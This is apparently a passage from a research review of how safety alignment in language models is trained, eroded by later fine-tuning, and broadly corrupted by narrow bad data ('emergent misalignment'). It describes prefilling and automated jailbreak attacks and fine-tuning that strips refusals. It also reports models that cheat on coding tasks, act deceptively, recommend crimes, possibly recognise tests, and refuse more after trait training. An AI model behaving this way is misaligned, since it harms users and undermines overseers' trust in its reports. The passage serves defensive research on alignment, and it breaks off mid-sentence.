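Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to the gradient. The SFT gradient is smaller for tokens that are already likely, so a refusal word that the base model gives a probability of 0.98 gets a gradient of only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues use the term "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to continue a response the way it began.

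The proof assumes that beyond some position $t_c$ the base model gives every next token of the training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. At those positions, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the weights can affect the logits. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the bound is about $0.14\,C$. The first update therefore mostly changes the predictions for early tokens. The later predictions stay almost as confident as before, so the second update also changes them little. With a small enough learning rate, the same argument applies to each of a fixed number of steps. The proof also covers DPO, because the gradient that lowers the probability of a harmful response is just as small wherever the model is nearly certain of the next token.

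Real models are less certain than this. When Lyu and colleagues measured the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5 for exact tokens. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, so it guarantees no suppression. The theorem describes how the mechanism works in an ideal case, and real models show a weaker form of the same tendency.

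Bach and colleagues instead attribute the weak signal to position itself. In their account, the gradient from a late token passes through a longer context and gets diluted, while early tokens gain influence because every later prediction depends on them. But these models are transformers, which use the same weights at every position, so it is not obvious why this would leave the later tokens undertrained.

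The two accounts differ on how hard it should be for a model to learn to refuse late in a response. It should be hard if position is the main cause, but easy if predictability is, because the base model assigns a low probability to a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, which makes the gradient large. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples of such refusals, and it learned quickly.

### Training models to recover

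Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part. Half of the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The training data also includes harmless instructions with responses written by the original model, which preserve its ordinary behaviour.

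After training, the rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent after a 5-token harmful opening, and from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent after a 40-token one. The training also protected against attacks it had not included. An automated search for text that makes the model comply succeeded on 18.4 per cent of HEx-PHI requests, down from 36.5. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

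So few examples may have been enough partly because the model already represents the harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and probed the activations there. The further a harmful response had gone, the more clearly these activations separated it from a harmless one. Activations at the response's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Recovery training might therefore only need to connect the output to information the model already computes.

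Lyu and colleagues argue that protecting a longer opening is not enough, because harmful text can also redirect a response that has already refused for many tokens. Their training method cuts off a refusal at 32 random positions and adds a short harmful passage at each. It then picks the position where the current model is most likely to continue the harmful text rather than refuse, and trains the model to refuse from there. The table gives the share of harmful outputs when the harmful passage is 50 tokens long.

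| Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Passage at the start | Passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from the worst position | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Recovery from openings carries over only partly to the middle of a response. On another benchmark, training on the worst position also reduced the automated search's success rate from 34.5 to 2.5 per cent. The baseline is the original chat model, however, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing the worst position from that of extra safety training.

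Bach and colleagues targeted tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words. They first lowered the scores of these tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, in proportion to the difference between the two models. The success rate of attacks that supply the first four tokens of the response fell from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, and eight of nine benchmark scores changed by less than two points. Running two models at once takes a lot of compute, so they then trained the effect into a single model. They penalised large logits on these tokens in harmful contexts and had the model imitate a teacher whose logits were 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. They report that attack success fell by 48 to 98 per cent across Llama and Qwen models. The result is promising but doesn't settle the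 dispute about gradients, because exaggerating every difference between the aligned and base models could help regardless of what made the differences at later tokens small.

Preference training can also affect later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), DPO with its training data presented in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The small gradient at later tokens therefore seems to result more from the usual data and schedule than from a fixed limit of the method.

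### Putting the safety decision in the reasoning

Reasoning models can assess a request in their chain of thought before they write the first word of the reply. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train this assessment directly. They first use SFT on harmful requests, each paired with reasoning that identifies and explains the danger and a refusal that offers a safe alternative. They then use RL with four scores from a second language model: whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content, whether they agree with each other, and whether the answer offers useful advice. Sun and colleagues drop requests the model already handles well and concentrate on those of moderate difficulty.

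Safety training of this kind can make a model worse at mathematics or code. To prevent that, they compute one gradient $g_s$ for safety and another $g_r$ for reasoning tasks, and replace the first with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

The formula leaves the safety gradient unchanged unless it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, in which case it removes the conflicting component and keeps the rest. With $g_s = (2,-1)$ and $g_r = (0,1)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(2,0)$. The guarantee holds for small steps and for the reasoning tasks in the training mix. Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer needless refusals, with no loss of general reasoning, in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters.

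A chain of thought is also text that the model continues token by token, so the consistency problem can recur inside it. Sun and colleagues warn that during long deliberation a model can drift towards accommodating a harmful request, and that it can reveal harmful details in its reasoning even when its final answer is a refusal. They therefore score the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Why further fine-tuning undoes alignment

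Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two gradient steps and 87.9 per cent after six. The loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed the most. The gradient explanation also accounts for this, because the aligned model gives a harmful opening a very low probability, which training has to raise a lot. Given that opening, the rest of the harmful answer was already fairly likely and needs little change.

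Their remedy is to hold the opening in place during fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

This has the same gradient as SFT except that each token gets its own weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the aligned model. The constant $\beta_t$ controls how fast the weight shrinks. Qi and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times more likely, its weight is about 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$ but 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$, so the model can learn new content while its opening words stay nearly fixed.

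With this loss, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised the harmful response rate to only 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for standard SFT. The loss also helped when the data was harmless. Training on dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4 per cent with standard SFT but only 3.2 per cent with this loss, and the summaries were almost as good. On school maths problems, the Llama model's accuracy was about four points lower than with standard SFT. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models on its own servers could impose such a loss, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

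Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason for this fragility in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which is that models see far more pretraining data than alignment data. They treat a language model as a compression program, since text that is easier to predict can be encoded more briefly. Under their assumptions, adding a small amount of new data worsens the fit to both datasets, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set worsens roughly 10,000 times faster. They call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the soft spring much more than the stiff one.

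The theorem describes a model fitted to all the data together, whereas developers fine-tune in sequence, so the argument depends more on the experiments. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained pairs of them on each other's responses. Moving back towards the earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss than moving forward in all 27 comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoint writes more predictable text. In another experiment, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. The fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This is worrying if it continues at larger scales, but the tests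 stopped at 7 billion parameters.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) builds on Ren and Sutherland's decomposition and traces the erosion of alignment to the SFT update itself. SFT lowers the probability of likely tokens the most, so if a model nearly always refuses in the same words, training it on unrelated text makes those words much less likely, and nothing in the new data raises their probability again.

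Let $S^+$ be the probability that the model will end up giving an aligned response from the current point, and $S^- = 1 - S^+$. Let $p^+$ be the distribution of the next token among the responses that turn out aligned, $p^-$ the same among the others, and $q$ the distribution in the training data. If each prediction affects only itself, the change in alignment is proportional to the sum of two terms:

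$$\underbrace{-S^+\sum_i (p^+_i)^2 + S^-\sum_i (p^-_i)^2}_{\text{rebound}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_i (p^+_i - p^-_i)\, q_i}_{\text{drive}}$$

Suppose that 90 per cent of responses are aligned and that the unaligned ones begin equally often with each of ten tokens. If every aligned response begins with the same token, the rebound term is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If the aligned responses begin equally often with each of ten other tokens, the term is only $-0.08$, so refusals with varied first tokens should last longer under later training.

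Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safety examples, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower sets lost it faster when fine-tuned on either harmful answers or a general instruction dataset. A few steps of harmless training also largely reversed the effects of fine-tuning models to misbehave. Unlike Ji and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that models returned quickly to baseline however long the first stage of training had lasted.

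They also found that the first alignment still has an effect after it is reversed. They aligned models, reversed the alignment until safety was back near its original level, and then aligned them again. The longer the first alignment had lasted, the faster the second one worked, even though the models started from matched scores. A return to the pretrained state would not produce this difference. The theory covers only SFT with limited data, and nobody can measure the two forces directly in a large model, so the observed behaviour fits the theory but doesn't confirm its internal quantities.

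### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Developers often need to add skills to an aligned model, so it matters which training method disturbs its other behaviour least. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and taught a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with SFT and with RL at different settings. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They tested the language models on older skills such as general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. As the RL models improved at the new task, their older skills barely changed. SFT models that did equally well on the new task lost much more of their older skills, especially after training on mathematics.

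To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify pictures of clothes and to identify handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any digit of the same parity as a correct answer. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Because many answers are correct, a network can reach full accuracy with very different output distributions. Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence between the original and trained models on the *new* task. This curve fit with $R^2 = 0.96$, while measures of how far the weights or activations had moved reached at most 0.58. In the language models the fit was looser, at 0.71.

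They then worked out which set of correct labels would keep the small network closest to its starting point and used SFT to train it on those labels. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL. How much a model forgot depended on the distribution it learned, and RL itself gave no extra protection.

RL stays close to the original model because it learns from responses that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.6, correct answer B with 0.2 and a wrong answer with 0.2. Keeping only its correct samples and renormalising gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, a divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ of 0.22. SFT on an outside dataset that always uses B also makes the model always correct, but moves it to a divergence of 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering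 out the wrong answers gives the closest distribution with perfect reward, and that under idealised conditions RL converges to the closest such policy the model can represent. The proof uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting, but in the small network the proof's direction predicted forgetting almost as well ($R^2 = 0.93$).

Lai and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation, that RL preserves old skills better than SFT because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full RL. SimPO, which also learns from wrong answers but takes them from another model, forgot about as much as SFT. These results favour on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers, as the explanation, at least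 on that task.

The older skills in these tests did not include refusing harmful requests, and the language models had only 3 billion parameters, so applying the result to alignment is an extrapolation. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they do not know why a large change on the new task damages old skills.

### Choosing data, penalties and the order of stages

The simplest way to add a skill is to sample several responses from the current model and train on the correct ones. If the model almost never succeeds, the developer needs outside examples and should prefer ones to which the model already assigns fairly high probability. Recovery training can't limit itself to likely text, because it teaches the model to respond to text it would rarely write. Qi and colleagues limited the side effects by mixing the original model's own answers to harmless requests into the training data.

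Developers can measure the KL divergence on the new task during a run without any of the old training data, so they could use it as an early warning or a reason to stop. But an average over the whole response may miss the change that matters most for safety. Fine-tuning can undo refusals by changing the model's predictions for the first few tokens, which would barely affect an average over several hundred. It makes sense to track those tokens separately, and to penalize divergence there more strongly when alignment is as shallow as in Qi's models.

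The re-alignment experiments give some support for replay (mixing earlier alignment examples into later training or adding a short refresher at the end). If earlier alignment makes later alignment faster, a refresher should need little training. But Huang and colleagues tested re-alignment as a separate stage after alignment had been reversed, not mixed into ordinary skill training. Their results also suggest that varied alignment examples work better than a stock refusal.

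The evidence on the order of stages is weaker, since none of these studies compared different orders of the same stages. Later training erodes earlier training, so aligning the model last seems safer than aligning it only at the beginning, and on-policy RL seems a better choice than SFT on outside data for any training that follows alignment. Early alignment may still help by making the final stage faster. However, models that Huang and colleagues made misaligned and then repaired became misaligned again after only a few steps of harmful training, so a good safety score after the final stage doesn't show that the earlier damage is gone.

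## Why training on a narrow behaviour changes a model broadly

Some narrow training sets erode a model's refusals and also cause harmful behaviour outside the training task. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, can start to praise dictators or recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, which is now known by the title of their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*.

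### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other chat models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. They then asked the models open questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 preregistered questions.

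Models trained on secure code stayed aligned. Models trained on insecure code also mostly stayed aligned when the requests in the training data said the code was for a security course. The answers in this educational control were nearly identical to the ones that caused misalignment, so flawed code can't be the whole cause. The request changes what the answer implies about the assistant, because it is helpful to give flawed code to a security teacher who asks for it, but not to a user who doesn't know it is flawed.

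According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The educational data may not work as a control in smaller models. When Nadaf trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational data did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

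The effect also occurs with training data other than code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

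Forgetting safety training can't explain these results. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also produced the effect with RL by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so this suggests that the misaligned behaviour was already easy for the model to reach.

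### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

One explanation is that training data acts as evidence about who is speaking. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of author, including malicious ones. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the assistant is malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to give a certain kind of flawed answer. Three such answers multiply the odds by 1,000, which raises the probability that the assistant is malicious from 1 to 91 per cent. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation, but when a model is trained on bad car advice, strengthening a malicious character would lower the loss, and would also affect the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as banks.

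Wang and colleagues used an SAE to look for such a character. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity on the evaluation questions had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o along each feature's direction and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.

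The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and to prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a new identity. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire. Some reasoning models trained with RL mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

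The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is limited evidence, because Wang and colleagues had used nine of those misaligned models to rank the features. A better test came from a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. It scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation, but the feature had become more active and the model was more deceptive on other tests.

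Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before any harmful fine-tuning. He had a Qwen model generate a response, then ran the model on that response under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the response was the same both times, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The sets of directions from different areas had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means complete overlap and random directions would give about 0.0008.

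Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. This is strong causal evidence, though from a single model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have removed the model's ability to act as any kind of bad adviser. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, about a third of the misalignment disappeared, so other mechanisms may also contribute.

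Models trained on different bad data also seem to change in the same way. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Soligo, Turner and colleagues that such models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. Nadaf found similar agreement among three published models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind.

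### Why training finds the general solution

A persona shared between domains makes broad misalignment possible, but the model could still have learned to give bad advice only about cars. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that the general solution is easier for the optimiser to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe this argument in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) as relying on measures of efficiency and stability. Broadly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model greatly reduces the loss, and stable if small disturbances don't undo it.

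Gradient descent favours a general solution when it is more efficient than a narrow one. Suppose that moving one unit along a general direction raises the log-odds of bad advice by 2 in every domain, while moving one unit along a narrow direction raises them by 1, and only for questions about cars. Gradient descent moves along each direction in proportion to its effect, so it moves twice as far along the general one. The general direction then accounts for four fifths of the increase in log-odds on car questions. Its effects in other domains don't change the training loss, because all the training questions are about cars.

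Nadaf's measurements partly fit this picture. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along weight directions associated with the persona as along random ones, so small movements there have large effects. But he derived those directions from the updates of misaligned models, and we would expect training to favour directions to which the loss is sensitive anyway.

If a narrow solution exists but is hard to reach, a different training schedule might reach it. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of its current solution. They looked for a run that fitted the data at least as well as another run but stayed better aligned. The apparent differences in alignment shrank as they sampled more answers, and they found no meaningful example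 of such a run. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. This is consistent with the efficiency argument, but all the schedules may have led to the same solution, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about the alternatives.

The same study shows that harmful behaviour spreads unevenly, with some questions drawing far more harmful answers than others. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores afterwards. Fine-tuning also moved the activations on training and test questions in similar directions, and the directions were more similar where the activations had already overlapped. Bakman and colleagues' results on animal breeding and gender were consistent with this. A general persona and similarity between particular questions may both contribute to the spread.

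One result doesn't fit the persona account well. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Good chemistry answers shouldn't suggest a malicious author, so part of the change probably comes from fine-tuning on unfamiliar text in general.

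### Training a model against its own beliefs

Bad medical advice is harmful in itself, and a developer could try to filter it out. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether training on false but harmless answers has the same effect. They generated wrong answers to questions in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, had the model rewrite them to be progressively more wrong, and sorted the results into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level 1 answer is Madrid and a level 5 answer is that it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level, with correct answers as a control.

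In mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the worst. In all four subjects, the less probable the model had found the training answers before training, the more misaligned it became. The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but in multiple-choice questions they still assigned the true answer a higher probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this conflict between what the model says and what it still represents as true causes the misalignment. That would fit the persona account, since someone who confidently states what they know to be false is dishonest.

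Very wrong answers are also absurd, and the absurdity could explain why their effects differ from those of subtly wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, the opposite of what the belief account predicts. However, their grader excluded satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them.

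A second experiment separates belief from absurdity better. For each of 12 recent events that the model knew about, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built two datasets asserting the same false outcome. To write the "instructed" version, they told a model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive" version, they described a world in which the outcome had happened and told the model that it was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. To measure how much belief in the truth survived, they applied a probe that scores how true the model finds a statement:

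$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false ones}}{\text{standard deviation on unrelated text}}$$

After training on the instructed data, models that still believed the truth more strongly gave more misaligned answers ($r = 0.96$ on Betley and colleagues' questions). The immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed version for 11 of the 12 facts, and most models trained on it came to score the false outcome as more true than the real one. These results don't establish that belief is the cause, because the text of the instructed answers may have retained some trace of deception. A model told to deceive wrote those answers, and a classifier using only word counts could tell the two datasets apart.

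Ordinary safety filters would miss the false-fact data. Llama Guard, a classifier that screens text for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false-fact dataset. By contrast, it and a second filter caught 76 to 99 per cent of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. Persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that represent character traits, responded to the falsehood but couldn't be used to predict which version would cause more misalignment.

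This suggests that developers could check labels against the model's own predictions before training on them. They could compare the probability the model gives each label with the probability it gives the most likely alternative, and have a person review the strongest disagreements. Deleting those labels automatically would be a mistake, because some will be right where the model is wrong or out of date, and these are the most important to train on.

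When a disputed label is right, the immersive result suggests presenting it with the reasons and consequences that make it credible. Developers should then test belief as well as recall, because a model can repeat an update perfectly without accepting it. They could ask about the fact in multiple-choice form or run a truthfulness probe. The experiments used only falsehoods, so nobody has yet shown that true updates cause the same harm when a model rejects them. They also used only SFT, on Qwen and Gemma models.

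### Training beneficial traits

If bad behaviour in one area spreads to others, good behaviour might spread too. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment at OpenAI designed to test this. The researchers chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong, and 12 subject areas. A language model generated conversations for combinations of traits and subject areas, each with criteria for grading the response. In one conversation, a user about to publish a health article asks whether a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier really exists. The criteria reward the assistant for retracting the claim plainly and inventing no new citations.

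Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of RL. The baseline used only OpenAI's standard training data. For the other model, trait conversations replaced 5 per cent of that data. The trait model's score on new conversations of the same kind rose to 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. It also did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety and health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Jagadeesh and colleagues count 30 of the differences as statistically significant improvements and 3 as significant regressions.

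To test transfer between domains, they trained another model whose 5 per cent came only from health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The gain on Betley and colleagues' misalignment questions was small, from 0.840 to 0.877, and not statistically significant. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

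The reward mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas it improved on seven with the trait reward.

Some of the improvement comes from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday chat. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that when neither model refused, the trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. But seven of those 20 measure the trained traits themselves, and on the other 13 the average gain is about 0.06 and close to zero for scheming and for deception in the chain of thought. So some broad improvement remains after excluding refusals and the trained traits, but it is smaller than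 the headline result and may be absent for some of the most worrying behaviours.

The trait model may also have learned to recognise tests. This is less likely to matter on the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic. The model did better on 14 of them, though by only 3.6 points on average.

Jagadeesh and colleagues finally tried to undo the training by fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

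| Evaluation | Model before RL | Model after trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the one with trait training. The comparison model had received no RL, so standard RL might have given the same protection, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested harmful prompts instead of fine-tuning, they did use a baseline trained with standard RL. A prompt asking for bad medical guidance lowered that baseline's average health score by 0.251 and the trait model's by 0.119.

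All of this evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show that trait training works by strengthening a good persona. In the researchers' own survey of 13 OpenAI models, alignment evaluations correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.107 on average. A single trait of "being aligned" therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the results.

### Choosing a data mix

The share of bad data needed to cause broad misalignment depends on the domain. Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in a training set of 6,000 and saw misalignment appear at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. These thresholds are not safe limits, because the toxic persona feature became more active at 5 per cent, when the evaluations did not yet detect misalignment. Monitoring this feature could therefore give an early warning during a training run.

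Spreading bad examples across domains may not dilute their effect. When Nadaf divided a fixed number of bad examples among four domains, the probability of misaligned answers rose more than the effects of each domain alone would predict. The excess was small, and grading the model's answers didn't clearly confirm it. Still, a low rate of bad examples in every domain isn't obviously safer than a higher rate in one domain, and it is harder to notice.

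Preference data needs the same checks. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed its preferences in seven others. The same data affected the underlying language model less completely. A corrupted reward model would pass its preferences on to every model trained with it.

OpenAI's result supports reserving a small share of RL for difficult situations that test the model's character, with the trait named in the reward. Covering several domains seems sensible, although health alone worked well. Developers should track refusals in ordinary conversations as well as alignment scores, since both went up.

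Clean data is most useful late in training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than fine-tuning on secure code did. However, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), whose work Villegas-Suarez and colleagues summarise, found that diluting the bad data or adding harmless training afterwards can hide misalignment from general evaluations, while the model still misbehaves on prompts that resemble the original training data. Developers who repair a model this way should therefore also test it on prompts that resemble the bad data.

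## How teaching principles first changes what fine-tuning teaches

Good demonstrations can also teach the wrong thing, because they usually fit more than one motive. Suppose an assistant in the training data always prefers cream cheese to Brie. It may value affordable things, or American things, or it may just like cream cheese. Which motive the model learns depends on what it already associates with the assistant.

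The rough calculation used for the malicious persona also applies here. Suppose the model starts with a 9 per cent probability that the assistant values affordability, 1 per cent that it values American culture and 90 per cent that it has neither value. Each cheese demonstration is 90 per cent likely if the assistant has either value and 50 per cent likely if it has neither. After ten demonstrations, the three probabilities are about 88, 10 and 2 per cent. The odds still favour affordability over American culture by 9 to 1, and more cheese data would not change them. This suggests that a developer could choose the value by shifting the odds before fine-tuning begins.

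### How model spec midtraining works

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training stage. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Developers normally fine-tune a model on conversations in which the assistant follows the spec. Li and colleagues add a step between pretraining and this fine-tuning, in which they train the model on a large and varied set of synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. The documents are meant to teach the model what the assistant values and why, and the fine-tuning then teaches it to act on those values.

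*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic generates similar documents for its own Claude models. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for scepticism about AI progress. It then drafts several documents for each subtype, with the constitution in its prompt, and a new instance of Claude reviews and rewrites every draft. The instructions allow criticism of the constitution, so that the tone varies, but forbid examples of Claude misbehaving.

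The format of the training data seems to matter. When Kutasov and colleagues turned the documents into questions and answers about the assistant's values, the trained models recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more of its contents. The researchers suspect that models have already learned to take in facts from documents, whereas chat training on unfamiliar facts may also teach a model that the assistant invents facts.

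### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues tested the method on two copies of Llama 3.1-8B. They trained one copy on documents that attributed the assistant's cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to an attachment to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The effects were weaker in copies that were trained on the documents and general instruction data but not on the cheese chats.

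That last comparison leaves some doubt about the mechanism. Documents that praise affordability might make a model favour cheap things whatever the fine-tuning data, with the cheese data adding a separate push of its own. If the documents really change what the model learns from the cheese data, the combination should have more effect than the two parts added together. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this by computing

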